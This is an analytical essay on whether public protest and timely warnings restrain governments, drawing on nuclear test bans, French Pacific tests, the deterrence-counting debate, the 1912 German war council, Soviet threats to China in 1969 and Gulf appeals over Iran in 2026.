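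The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of August 1961. The United States and Britain soon followed. Public concern had helped bring the three governments into the moratorium, but it could not keep them there once one decided to leave.

### Why the treaty came in 1963

Protest continued after the tests resumed, but negotiations made little progress until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Wittner accepts that the crisis gave the test ban new impetus. Kennedy also had his own reasons for wanting a ban. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, he had supported one since 1956 because he believed it would keep other countries from obtaining nuclear weapons.

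The main obstacle was inspection. To tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union. Khrushchev thought they would settle for two to four visits a year and persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed.

Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. He met Khrushchev for more than three hours in December 1962 and for six in April 1963, when Khrushchev finally accepted that the quarrel over inspections was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to propose an end to the Cold War and drafted material for the speech Kennedy gave at American University on 10 June. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on a treaty by 25 July.

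Cousins was a trusted private intermediary whom both leaders found useful, so his success is partly evidence for quiet diplomacy rather than public protest. Wittner answers that Cousins's standing came from leading a mass movement. The movement mattered again when the treaty needed Senate approval. Cousins ran the public campaign for ratification, and senators approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

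The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but allowed them underground. Von Hippel and colleagues explain that American opponents of a full ban claimed the Soviets could muffle underground explosions in huge caverns, while the Soviets feared a large quota of inspections. Allowing underground tests suited both sides because they no longer had to settle this argument.

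The compromise also removed most of the harm that people had been protesting against. A government that cared only about protest would have chosen it, but so would one that cared only about verification, because other countries can detect an atmospheric explosion without sending inspectors. So the terms of the treaty do not show which concern was decisive. Protest put testing on the agenda, but the missile crisis better explains why the two leaders reached agreement when they did. Probably neither would have been enough if the treaty had stopped them from developing new warheads.

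Testing continued underground after the partial ban. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* acknowledges that popular pressure for a complete ban faded once fallout was no longer a major worry. Many activists thought the danger had passed, and others turned to the Vietnam War. The partial ban was a victory for public health, but by reducing fallout it also removed the campaign's best argument against the arms race.

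### French tests in the Pacific

Three decades later, campaigners faced a different kind of case when France decided to resume nuclear testing. It had suspended its tests in April 1992, but on 13 June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced eight more in the South Pacific, to run from September until May 1996. The Los Angeles Times article *France to Resume Nuclear Weapons Tests* (1995) reported his reasoning that French scientists wanted data that would let them replace live tests with computer simulations, and that France would then sign a treaty banning all tests.

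The reaction was larger than the French government had expected. By early September about three million people had signed petitions, including 1,200 French scientists, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Greenpeace sailed to the test site at Mururoa atoll, where French commandos boarded its ship. After the first explosion, on 5 September, rioters wrecked much of central Papeete, the capital of French Polynesia. Japan, Australia and New Zealand protested to France, and The Spokesman-Review's *France Sets Off Nuclear Explosion* described boycotts of French wine, cheese and fashion spreading across the region.

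This resembled Keck and Sikkink's boomerang, since Polynesians had few votes in France but foreign governments and Greenpeace could take up their cause. The tests also divided the European Union. Only Britain openly defended France, and EU members rejected France's suggestion that its bomb could protect them too.

The boycotts did little economic damage. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* found hardly any effect beyond a dip in sales of well-known wines in Japan and northern Europe, and France remained the world's most popular tourist destination. The French analyst Dominique Moïsi thought the main damage was diplomatic and political.

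France carried out six of the eight tests, the last on 27 January 1996. Two days later Chirac announced a "definitive end" to them and promised to lead the drive for a worldwide ban. France signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that year.

Paradowski (2021) writes that criticism, protests and boycotts forced Chirac to stop after six nuclear tests. But Chirac said that the tests had succeeded and had secured France a modern and viable defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France Ends Nuclear Tests, to Press for Ban*. On this account, France stopped because it had the data it wanted.

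The sequence of events supports Chirac's explanation for most of what happened. He had promised in June, before the worst of the protests, to stop testing by the following May and sign a ban. The outcry peaked around the first test, and France then carried out five more. At most, protest prevented two tests and ended the series about four months early.

Public opinion may well have prevented the last two of the eight planned French tests. Although Chirac had called his decision to test irrevocable, the later tests in a series probably add less information than the earlier ones, so modest political damage could have outweighed the value of the last two. He also had reason to finish early because he was due in Washington within days and in Asia a month after that. *Chirac hopes to repair image by ending tests*, in The Irish Times, judged that he would have been unwelcome in Asia if the tests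 had continued. It interpreted the cut from eight tests to six as some compromise with world opinion. Only the French weapons designers could say how much they would have learned from the seventh and eighth tests.

Counting cancelled tests may also understate the effect of public pressure, as counting successful sanctions understates the effect of sanctions, because protesters mobilise against governments that have already decided to accept public opposition. Apart from China, no other country had tested since 1992, and some of those governments may have held back partly because they expected a reaction like the one France received. The same expectation may have led Chirac to promise a ban when he announced the tests.

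### When public pressure works

Campaigners did best when a weapon harmed people who had no part in the dispute. Parents in neutral countries had no stake in the contest between Washington and Moscow, but their children drank milk contaminated by fallout from nuclear tests. Warheads in a silo hurt nobody until a war begins, which may be why protest did much less to limit arsenals than to limit testing.

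Someone must also be able to punish the government for ignoring the harm. Eisenhower had to consider allies and voters, and Chirac had to consider tourists, wine exporters and European partners. But a government sensitive to such pressure can still refuse. On 12 June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze in the nuclear arms race, and the Reagan administration did not agree to one.

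A narrow demand helps because outsiders can see whether the government has met it. They can check compliance with "No tests in the atmosphere", for example, because fallout would reveal a violation. With a broad demand such as "End the arms race", it is unclear what a government must do first or how anyone would know that it had done it.

The last condition is that the state has a substitute it can accept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values testing in the atmosphere at 5 and testing underground at 4. If it must choose between atmospheric tests and none, it will stop only when the political harm from protest exceeds 5. If it can move the tests underground, where few people object, harm of just over 1 is enough. A concession can therefore look large to campaigners even though the government gives up little.

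| Case | Harm to people outside the dispute | Demand | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 1958–61 | Fallout across the world | Stop all tests | None | Nearly three years without tests |
| Partial ban, 1963 | Fallout across the world | Stop tests above ground | Underground tests | A lasting treaty, and continued testing underground |
| French tests, 1995–96 | Risks to Pacific islanders | Cancel the series | Simulation, once France had its data | Six tests of eight, then a full ban |
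| Superpower arsenals | None before a war | Freeze or disarm | None that both sides accepted | Growth until about 1966 in the United States and 1985 in the Soviet Union |

Simulation also helps explain why governments have kept to the full ban. The 1996 treaty is still not in force, because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Yet according to von Hippel and colleagues, every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied since 1998. Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small secret tests, but von Hippel and colleagues report that the administrations have produced no evidence against Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence against China.

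### Open societies, closed societies and scientists

Public pressure affects some governments more than others. In the 1950s the Soviet government could encourage protest in the West while controlling it at home, although a few people there, including the physicist Andrei Sakharov, challenged its nuclear policy. When Sikkink lectured in 2000, a listener pointed out that Russian campaigners had failed to build an effective network over the war in Chechnya despite ample information about abuses, and Sikkink agreed that location matters.

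Protest could make a preventive war more likely if it slows an open state's weapons programme while a closed competitor keeps building. The balance of power would then shift faster toward the competitor, giving the open state more reason to attack before its position worsens. Protest reduces this danger only if it restrains both states or leads to limits that bind both.

Campaigners found another way to influence Soviet policy. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista (1999) concluded from Russian archives and interviews with activists and officials that campaigners from abroad sometimes played a crucial part in moderating it, by supplying information and ideas that a closed society lacked. Scientists could do this because they had standing with their own governments and already knew one another through meetings of Eastern and Western researchers, such as the Pugwash conferences.

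The physicist Evgeny Velikhov was one such link. He travelled to Britain with Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1984 and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power the following March. That August Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. In *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) argues that the moratorium owed much to individuals and groups who could bring their concerns to the leadership, and that it did not come from the Soviet defence and foreign ministries.

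Scientists then worked on a problem that the negotiators of 1963 had failed to solve, how to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. In May 1986 Velikhov signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to set up seismic stations around the Soviet and American test sites. By July American seismologists were installing instruments in Kazakhstan, close enough to the Soviet site to help tell the two apart.

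Much of this account comes from von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, who took part in the work and so have some incentive to rate it highly. Many observers think such activists had negligible influence and credit Reagan with ending the Cold War. The order of events supports a limited claim for the scientists. Gorbachev probably wanted to slow the arms race anyway, but Velikhov and his American colleagues gave him a specific measure and a way to verify it.

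They had less immediate success in Washington. Eisenhower had joined Khrushchev's nuclear test moratorium within months, but Reagan never joined Gorbachev's, which ended after 1986. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American tests for as long as the Soviets also refrained. The Senate did not have enough votes to force a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

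So the closed state moved years before the open one did. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, finds a similar pattern within Russia. After 1989, campaigners there were freer to promote their ideas but less successful in getting the government to carry them out. Under the old system, few outsiders could reach the leadership, but one who did could change policy by convincing a handful of people.

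## Whether warnings prevent attacks or only postpone them

Supporters of timely warnings expect a government to give up a planned attack once it learns who will oppose it. Sceptics expect it to return to the plan once the warning loses its force, because the rival that is building up its arms is still growing stronger.

Historians often can't tell whether a warning prevented an attack or only postponed it, because they don't know whether the warned government meant to attack. Germany, for example, may not have intended to attack in 1875, and a state with no such intention behaves after a warning just like a state that the warning stopped. Comparisons of warned governments are also skewed because outsiders tend to issue warnings once a crisis has begun, and the governments that are easiest to deter have usually kept out of it by then.

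### Thirty-four successes or two

The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett made the best-known attempt to count deterrence successes. They collected crises in which one state threatened to attack another and a third state, the defender, threatened to resist with force. Political scientists call this extended immediate deterrence, "extended" because the defender is protecting another state and "immediate" because a challenger has already made a threat. General deterrence keeps a state from making the threat at all.

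*What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett, 1984) covers 54 cases from 1900 to 1980. In a revised list of 58 cases, Huth and Russett counted 34, or 59 per cent, as successes. If that count is right, a warning backed by force works more often than not.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, reviewed the same material and accepted the definition but disputed most of the cases. They judged that only ten involved a challenger that seriously intended to attack and a defender that seriously intended to resist, and that at most two of the ten included a successful threat. According to Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, neither success lasted more than a few months.

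The two pairs of researchers disagreed mainly about how to tell what a government intended. Huth and Russett relied on behaviour, such as public threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein replied that governments move troops for many reasons, and they wanted documents or other evidence that a government really intended to attack. They excluded the Moroccan crisis of 1911, for instance, because they thought Germany never seriously considered attacking France.

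The two methods can lead to very different readings of the same case, as with Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946. Lebow and Stein cite historians who found no sign of an impending Soviet attack and regarded the pressure as purely diplomatic. Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, replied that British intelligence had reported Soviet military movements in March that were consistent with a possible use of force. They thought it irrelevant whether the Turks or the Americans had expected an attack.

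Huth and Russett replied more broadly that many governments have not released the documents that Lebow and Stein wanted, and that a researcher who already knows how a crisis ended needs fixed rules to avoid inferring people's intentions from the outcome. They also objected to including only the most determined challengers, because a warning might sway a government that is still probing and has not yet made up its mind.

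Lebow and Stein even disagreed with Huth and Russett about how long deterrence has to last to count as a success. In May 1967 Egypt's threats seemed to deter Israel from attacking Syria. Lebow and Stein counted this as a short-lived success, but Huth and Russett counted it as a failure because Israel attacked Syria in June, after going to war with Egypt.

The most durable success Lebow and Stein found was an American threat that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964. But as Fearon points out, the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid, not to fight, so the case did not meet the definition both sides had accepted. It is better evidence that leverage matters than that a military warning is enough.

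### Why the most believable warnings fail most often

Fearon argued that both pairs of researchers had overlooked how crises begin. A leader who makes a threat and then backs down looks weak at home, so a government that expects resistance will usually start a crisis only if it cares a great deal about the outcome. Such a government learns little from a warning because it has already taken resistance into account.

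This is a selection effect like the one Miller described for nuclear sanctions. In crises, it can make strong warnings look worse than weak ones, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a hundred states each want to seize something from a neighbour. Forty give up if they think the chance that an outsider will fight is above 20 per cent, another forty give up above 45 per cent, and the last twenty only above 90 per cent. A warning during the crisis raises their estimate of that chance by 30 percentage points.

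| What the states expect beforehand | Chance they see before the crisis | States that start a crisis | Chance they see after the warning | States that back down | States that attack | Success rate of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider will probably stand aside | 10% | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| The outsider may well fight | 50% | 20 | 80% | 0 | 20 | 0% |

The outsider that everyone takes seriously has the worse record of successful warnings, because its warnings never succeed once a crisis has begun. Yet only 20 states attack when they take the outsider seriously, compared with 60 when they do not, because its reputation deters most potential attackers before it issues a warning.

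Lebow and Stein excluded cases in which the threat was hard to believe, which left them with the cases in which the challenger was most determined. Fearon argues that this is why they found so few successes. In any one crisis, a more believable warning should still work better than a less believable one.

In the original study, Huth and Russett found that deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties to the state it was protecting and when the local military balance favoured the defender. Oddly, a formal alliance made no consistent difference. The same reasoning may explain this result, because challengers can see an alliance in advance. It may have scared off the less determined ones and left only those that would attack anyway.

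Later researchers have tried to build these choices into their statistics. Signorino and Tarar (2006) used a model in which each side anticipates the other and found that alliances and nuclear weapons do influence decisions in a crisis. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* introduced a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985 and added compromise as an outcome between success and failure.

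That extra category deals with another of Fearon's complaints. A challenger usually wants a concession more than a war, so without a warning the threatened state may give in during negotiations rather than be attacked. Germany may never have meant to attack France over Morocco in 1911, but France might have given up more if Germany had been sure that Britain would stand aside.

The totals cannot show how often warnings prevent wars. The 59 per cent success rate probably includes some states that were never going to attack, while the 20 per cent rate comes from the governments that were hardest to stop.

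### When postponing a war is enough

A warning that only delays an attack is still useful if the motive for war disappears during the delay. In the running example, the rival's share in a war fell from 0.8 to 0.4 within one year, and the outsider needed a threat of 3.3. Suppose instead that the same shift takes four years and the rival treats each year's warning as the last.

| Year | Rival's share in a war | Strike now | Wait, at most | Threat needed |
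|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 7 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 onwards | 0.4 | 3 | 3.7 | None |

Each warning postpones the war by a year, and four warnings prevent it because the build-up is then complete. At that point the rival has nothing more to fear from waiting, and a strike would do it more harm than good. However, if the rival expects the warnings to continue, the outsider needs a larger threat, as it does when the penalty is permanent.

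Whether warnings keep working depends largely on when the largest shift comes. If the rival's share falls from 0.8 to 0.75, then to 0.65 and finally to 0.4, the threats needed in the first three years are 0.15, 0.55 and 1.8. In this case, an outsider succeeds easily at first but needs a larger threat each year, so a warning that worked once may fail later even if it is just as strong.

For a single crisis, historians can ask whether the government had a plan of attack before the warning, whether its leaders discussed the warning, and what they did in later years. But Fearon argues that a rational government draws up war plans only after it has learned that bargaining is unlikely to get it what it wants, and by then a warning is unlikely to stop it. Historians who insist on a well-documented plan will therefore tend to select the cases in which warnings were least likely to work.

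### The Kaiser's meeting of December 1912

In the autumn of 1912 Serbia and its allies were defeating the Ottoman Empire in the First Balkan War, which alarmed Austria-Hungary. Russia backed Serbia and was modernising its army. Germany therefore feared for its ally Austria-Hungary in the short run and for itself in the longer run.

Kaiser Wilhelm II believed that a continental war was imminent. *War postponed* (Röhl, 2014) recounts that on 21 November he ordered his ambassadors to find out whether France would join Russia at once and which side Britain would take. In England, the Kaiser's brother, Prince Heinrich, put the question to Prince Louis of Battenberg, one of the Royal Navy's most senior admirals, on 4 December and to King George V two days later. The King replied that Britain would undoubtedly help France and Russia "under certain circumstances". Heinrich then told the Kaiser that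 England was peaceable and wanted to avoid a conflict.

A clearer message came through the German ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky. Lord Haldane, a member of the British cabinet speaking for the foreign secretary, told him that Britain would come to France's aid if Germany attacked it, because Britain could not tolerate a disturbance of the European balance of power. The Kaiser read the ambassador's report on Sunday 8 December and summoned his military chiefs to a meeting at eleven that morning, which the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not attend.

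Admiral Georg von Müller, the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, described the meeting in his diary. In *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, Müller reports that the Kaiser welcomed Haldane's message as a useful clarification for Germans whom the friendly British press had lulled into false security. The Kaiser said that Austria had to deal firmly with the Serbs, and that Germany could not avoid war if Russia supported the Serbs. He also said the navy should prepare to fight Britain with submarines and mines.

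Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff and a nephew of the field marshal who had alarmed Russell in 1875, called war inevitable and said "the sooner, the better". Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz answered that the navy would prefer to delay a major war by a year and a half. Moltke objected that the navy would not be ready even then, while the army's position would worsen because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster. Müller ended his account by remarking that the meeting had produced almost no results.

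Historians disagree about what the meeting decided. Fritz Fischer and Röhl see it as a decisive step towards the war of 1914. The year-and-a-half delay Tirpitz wanted would have ended in the summer of 1914, when Germany was due to finish widening the Kiel Canal for its largest warships. A press campaign to prepare the public began the day after the meeting, and the government then introduced the largest peacetime expansion of the army in German history.

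Others accept Müller's account. The men at the meeting set no date, and Müller complained that Moltke did not follow his own argument to its obvious conclusion, an ultimatum to Russia or France that would put the blame on them. It was also not unusual for German generals to discuss a preventive war. Epkenhans, in *Bismarck, Wilhelm II., and German Military Leadership*, describes an earlier war council at the bedside of the old Emperor in December 1887, and no war followed.

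Those who doubt that the "war council" decided on a war for 1914 have the better case. War broke out after an assassination that nobody at the meeting could have foreseen, and the head of government had not attended. But Müller's diary is good evidence of what the generals and admirals wanted, because he was not writing for the public and had no obvious reason to exaggerate Moltke's eagerness.

It is also unusually direct evidence that leaders discussed a warning. Haldane's message prompted the meeting and, as translated in Röhl's essay *Dress rehearsal in December* (2015), promised help to France "unconditionally". In response, the Kaiser stopped considering a war against Russia alone and told the navy to plan for a larger one that included Britain.

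The warning may still have contributed to the delay. The German fleet mattered far more in a war against Britain than in one against only Russia and France, so Haldane's message gave Tirpitz's request for more time much of its force. If so, the warning delayed war without reducing the wish for it. Moltke feared that Germany's opponents were arming faster, and waiting could only increase that fear.

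The events of 1914 suggest that the warning also lost its effect. By Fearon's account, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg told his assistant soon after promising to support Austria that he considered a war against Russia and France about as likely as a war confined to Serbia. Nineteen months after Haldane's warning, he still thought a war that included Britain was possible but less likely than either.

During the July 1914 crisis, Russian mobilisation quickly convinced German leaders that Russia would fight, but it did not deter them, because they had accepted that risk from the start. A much less certain signal from Britain had more influence. On the night of 29 July, Berlin received Grey's statement that Britain might not stand aside, and Bethmann Hollweg soon cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint. By then Austria had gone too far to turn back quickly, and news of the Russian mobilisation led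 him to give up.

This fits Fearon's argument that a warning has the most effect when the attacker had not expected it. It also supports Grey's critics, who think he should have given his warning earlier. But Grey would have been repeating a message that the Kaiser had received in December 1912, and the Kaiser had reacted then by preparing for war with Britain.

### A Soviet question over lunch

In 1969 the Soviet Union considered, or wanted others to think it was considering, an attack on China that would have been preventive in the strict sense. China had tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river, which marks part of their border, and in August they fought again in Xinjiang.

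On 18 August Boris Davydov, a second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department. According to the department's record of the conversation, published by the National Security Archive, Davydov asked directly what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman asked whether he was serious, and Davydov said he was. He said a strike would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and might discredit Mao Zedong so badly that his opponents could take over.

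A few days earlier, in an estimate dated 12 August, American intelligence agencies had seen at least some chance that Moscow would think it could hit China's nuclear sites without getting drawn into a long war, though they thought Moscow was unlikely to reach that conclusion.

Washington's reply was mild. On 5 September Elliot Richardson, the second-ranking official in the State Department, said in a speech that the United States would not exploit the quarrel between the two Communist powers. He added that the United States could not fail to be "deeply concerned" if it turned into a massive breach of the peace, but he did not threaten any penalty.

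Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, thought this still had not made the American position clear enough. In a memorandum of 29 September, he warned Nixon that the Soviets might take American reactions into account. He also suspected that Moscow was using its soundings to make China and others believe that Washington would quietly accept an attack, and he wanted to show that the United States was not cooperating.

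By then the danger was receding. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport on 11 September. Border talks opened on 20 October, and the Soviet Union never attacked China's nuclear sites.

The evidence that Moscow had a plan is much weaker than the evidence from Berlin in 1912. Davydov was a junior diplomat, and his question may have been part of a campaign to frighten Beijing into negotiating. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, later wrote that the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, favoured a massive nuclear attack. According to Shevchenko, the leadership was divided, and concern about the American reaction counted against an attack. His account supports the timely-warning view, but it is second-hand. American records of what Washington said and feared cannot show how the Politburo weighed it.

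If the Soviet soundings were meant as intimidation, they partly worked, since China agreed to talks under the threat of attack. In that case, the outcome was a compromise between the two countries, and the American statement may have had little to do with it. Moscow also had strong reasons of its own to hold back, since a strike might have missed some Chinese weapons and could have started a land war with the world's most populous country.

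Whatever stopped the Soviet Union from attacking China in 1969, it did not attack later either, and the Chinese build-up helps to explain why. China deployed more missiles that could reach Soviet territory, so a strike became more dangerous every year. The Soviet Union still feared China and kept large forces on the border, but it could no longer disarm China at little risk. This resembles the gradual shift in the numerical example, in which the rival stops wanting to attack once the build-up is complete.

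### The Gulf states and the war with Iran

President Trump held back from attacking Iran at least three times in 2026, each time after Gulf governments had urged restraint.

| Threatened attack | Stated grounds | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January | Iran's repression of protesters | The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February |
| 19 May | No acceptable deal to end the war, including a ban on Iranian nuclear weapons | New American strikes by 11 June |
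| 2 August | Loss of faith in talks on the nuclear programme and the Strait of Hormuz | Smaller clashes, and in November a decision to wait until 2027 before choosing whether to resume major strikes |

January's threat responded to Iran's treatment of its own people, not to a growing Iranian arsenal. It is therefore better evidence on whether outsiders can restrain an attacker than on whether they can prevent a preventive war. Trump's later justification was preventive. In November, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026), he said he would go to war again because the United States could not allow Iran to have a nuclear weapon. Iran denies that it is developing one.

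This change of grounds makes it hard to tell whether the appeals in January prevented an attack or only postponed one. If Trump had already wanted to attack Iran's nuclear programme and the protests gave him an opportunity, the appeals delayed the war by only a few weeks. If he had wanted only to punish the repression, the appeals may have prevented that attack, and the war in February was a separate decision. Either way, the Gulf states had not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

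The war hurt the governments that had argued against it. Iranian missiles and drones damaged energy sites and ports in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates before a truce on 8 April, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Iran Strike Called Off After Gulf Allies Appealed*. The Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and natural gas, remained almost closed.

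On 18 May Trump announced that he had suspended strikes planned for the next day because the leaders of those three states had asked him to. There is good evidence of a plan. Liptak, Hansler and colleagues (2026) report in *How Trump backed off on resuming Iran attacks* that the American military had chosen its targets, down to their grid coordinates, and divided the campaign into phases. The date is less certain, because some of their sources expected strikes at the start of that week and others at the end, and officials from some Gulf countries did not know an attack was imminent.

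There is also direct evidence that leaders discussed the appeal. A regional source told Liptak and colleagues that the administration had spoken separately with the three governments as Trump prepared to give his final authorisation. But American officials described him as reluctant to resume an unpopular and costly war. If he wanted to retreat from his own deadline, he had an obvious reason to say that his allies had asked him to. Müller's diary is more trustworthy on this point, because nobody at the Kaiser's meeting was explaining himself to the public.

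The appeals made in May postponed a US attack on Iran by about three weeks but did not prevent it. By 11 June the United States had launched two rounds of airstrikes after Trump blamed Tehran for stalled negotiations, and Iran had fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026).

On 17 June Trump signed an initial agreement that addressed Iran's build-up. Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, the material closest to weapons grade, and the United States waived sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil freely, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). By 8 July the truce had collapsed, as Turse reported in *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles* (2026).

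At the end of July Trump threatened to hit Iran "very hard", but on 2 August he said he had called off what would have been the biggest attack since the Second World War. He had asked the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, whether he would prefer an attack or a deal, and the prince had chosen a deal because nobody knows where such attacks lead. KIRO 7's *Trump says Gulf leaders' input weighed heavily in decision to hold off* reports that Trump also mentioned a request from unnamed Iranian officials. Qatari mediators had just given Tehran a proposal for reopening the strait, which gave Trump a reason to wait.

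### Why the Gulf states had a hearing

The Gulf governments warned the United States that Iran would retaliate against them, and the crown prince added that this could damage the world economy. They did not threaten to fight the United States or, as far as anyone has reported, to punish it. Iran's attacks in the spring had made their warning easy to believe. By threatening its neighbours, Iran had given them a reason to plead with Washington for restraint.

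The Gulf states also had leverage they did not need to mention. The Indian Express' *Why Trump's Gulf allies are frustrated with the US's Iran war strategy* explains that the United States depends on them for bases, airspace and intelligence in any long campaign against Iran. But they did not all want the same thing. Trump named the UAE among the states that had urged him to hold off in August, while senior officials said it had pressed him to take stronger action because Iran's Revolutionary Guards would compromise only under greater pressure.

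The Gulf states depend on American protection, which limits how hard they can press Washington. When their leaders met Trump in New York on 22 September, he was again considering a major escalation. *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears* (Al Lawati and Anderson, 2026) reports that the leaders feared both a wider war and a weaker American commitment to defend them.

Major strikes had apparently still not resumed by early December. In November Trump told the news site Axios that he would decide on new strikes after 1 January. According to IBC World News' *Trump delays decision on new Iran strikes*, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had sent the head of the Mossad to Washington to argue for another round of airstrikes, while US allies in the region stepped up efforts to prevent a return to full-scale war.

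It is unclear whether the Gulf states caused the longer pause after August. The war had raised American fuel prices, and voters' anger over it probably contributed to the Republicans' loss of both chambers of Congress on 3 November, as Pakistan Times' *Trump says Iran wants to end war but has yet to offer* notes. The American navy was also blockading Iran, so Trump could keep up the pressure without a new air campaign. In early December he said that the United States could wait or resume its attack very quickly, while Qatar and the UAE discussed new talks with Vice-President JD Vance, according to Fakti.bg's *Тръмп чака Иран да предприеме стъпки за край на войната*.

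In the Soviet case, waiting made a strike steadily more dangerous, but it has not done so in Iran's case, because Iran has not acquired a weapon that would deter the United States, and the enriched uranium that Washington fears is still in dispute. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, insists that the uranium stay in the country and wants an agreement that would prevent another war. Trump wants certainty that Iran will never build a bomb. The Gulf states have won time for negotiators to look for terms that satisfy both, but they have not been able to guarantee Iran against another American attack or the United States against an Iranian bomb.

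## Whether a warning should be private or public

Lord Haldane warned Germany privately in 1912, through its ambassador. The Gulf governments also approached Trump privately in May 2026, though he then announced what they had asked for. People who trust public opinion to restrain governments need the danger to be made public. Publicity matters less to those who think a timely warning is enough, since a private warning may reach a government before it has committed itself.

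Nuclear tests allow a fairly direct comparison. To test underground, a state has to dig a shaft and bring in equipment that a satellite may photograph, so outsiders sometimes learn of a test in time to object. They detected South Africa's preparations in 1977 and India's in 1995, but missed India's in 1998.

### Why a public threat is easier to believe

The main argument for publicity is based on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat in public and then backing down. Fearon developed the idea in 1994.

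Suppose an outsider would lose 3, perhaps in exports, by punishing a state that is building up its arms. If the outsider made its threat in private and the builder ignored it, the outsider would lose nothing by backing down. The builder can see this and keeps arming. If the outsider made the threat on television and would lose 5 with its voters by backing down, it would lose less by punishing the builder, so the builder has reason to believe the threat.

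Schultz (2009), in *Selective threats, effective threats*, makes a related argument about democracies. Where politics is open, a government cannot easily hide its intentions, so it bluffs less. Its opponents should therefore take the threats it does make more seriously.

*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* describes a survey experiment in which public threats were only slightly more convincing than private ones. The 1,203 American participants judged how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis, and both kinds of threat raised their estimates. The participants were ordinary citizens, and a foreign minister may read threats differently. Gill and Spirling point out that theories of secret diplomacy are easier to propose than to test, because researchers rarely see what leaders learn in private.

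An outsider may also have lower audience costs than a state defending its own territory, because its voters may hardly notice if it fails to punish one foreign country for threatening another.

Exposure can still help by bringing in other states. Once they know about a hidden programme, they can stop supplying it or call for action at the United Nations, and a government that would rather keep trading finds it harder to ignore the programme.

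### How a private threat can be just as effective

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which leaders on both sides answer to people at home. In this model, a private threat is less believable than a public one because the sender can drop it without embarrassment. But the target can also give in without embarrassment, so it needs less convincing. Kurizaki shows that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a public threat that the target fully believes.

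Some invented numbers show the target's side of this. Suppose that going ahead with a test is worth 4 to the target if the outsider does nothing and −6 if the outsider punishes it. If *q* is the chance of punishment, going ahead is worth

4(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 4 − 10*q*

If the threat is private, giving up the test is worth 0 to the target, so it gives up the test when *q* is above 40 per cent. If the threat is public, giving up the test also brings a humiliation worth −3, so the target does so only when *q* is above 70 per cent.

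Publicity then does harm if it makes the threat more believable, but not by enough to offset the humiliation of backing down. If it raises *q* from 45 to 65 per cent, the target goes ahead with a test that a private threat would have stopped. If the humiliation is worth −7, the target goes ahead even when punishment is certain.

Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the Alaska boundary dispute, in which President Theodore Roosevelt privately threatened Britain over the border with Canada. Katagiri and Min, who studied crisis diplomacy through declassified documents, add that when talks start between heads of government, they are less likely to stay private and the leaders are more likely to posture.

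The outsider doesn't fully control whether its threat stays private, because another government or a newspaper may make the matter public first, as happened in 1977 and 1995.

### What the evidence gives away

An outsider with satellite pictures must also decide who sees them, since pictures that prove its case also show the target how good its camera is. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal what they know about another state's violations but hold back because doing so would expose how they found out.

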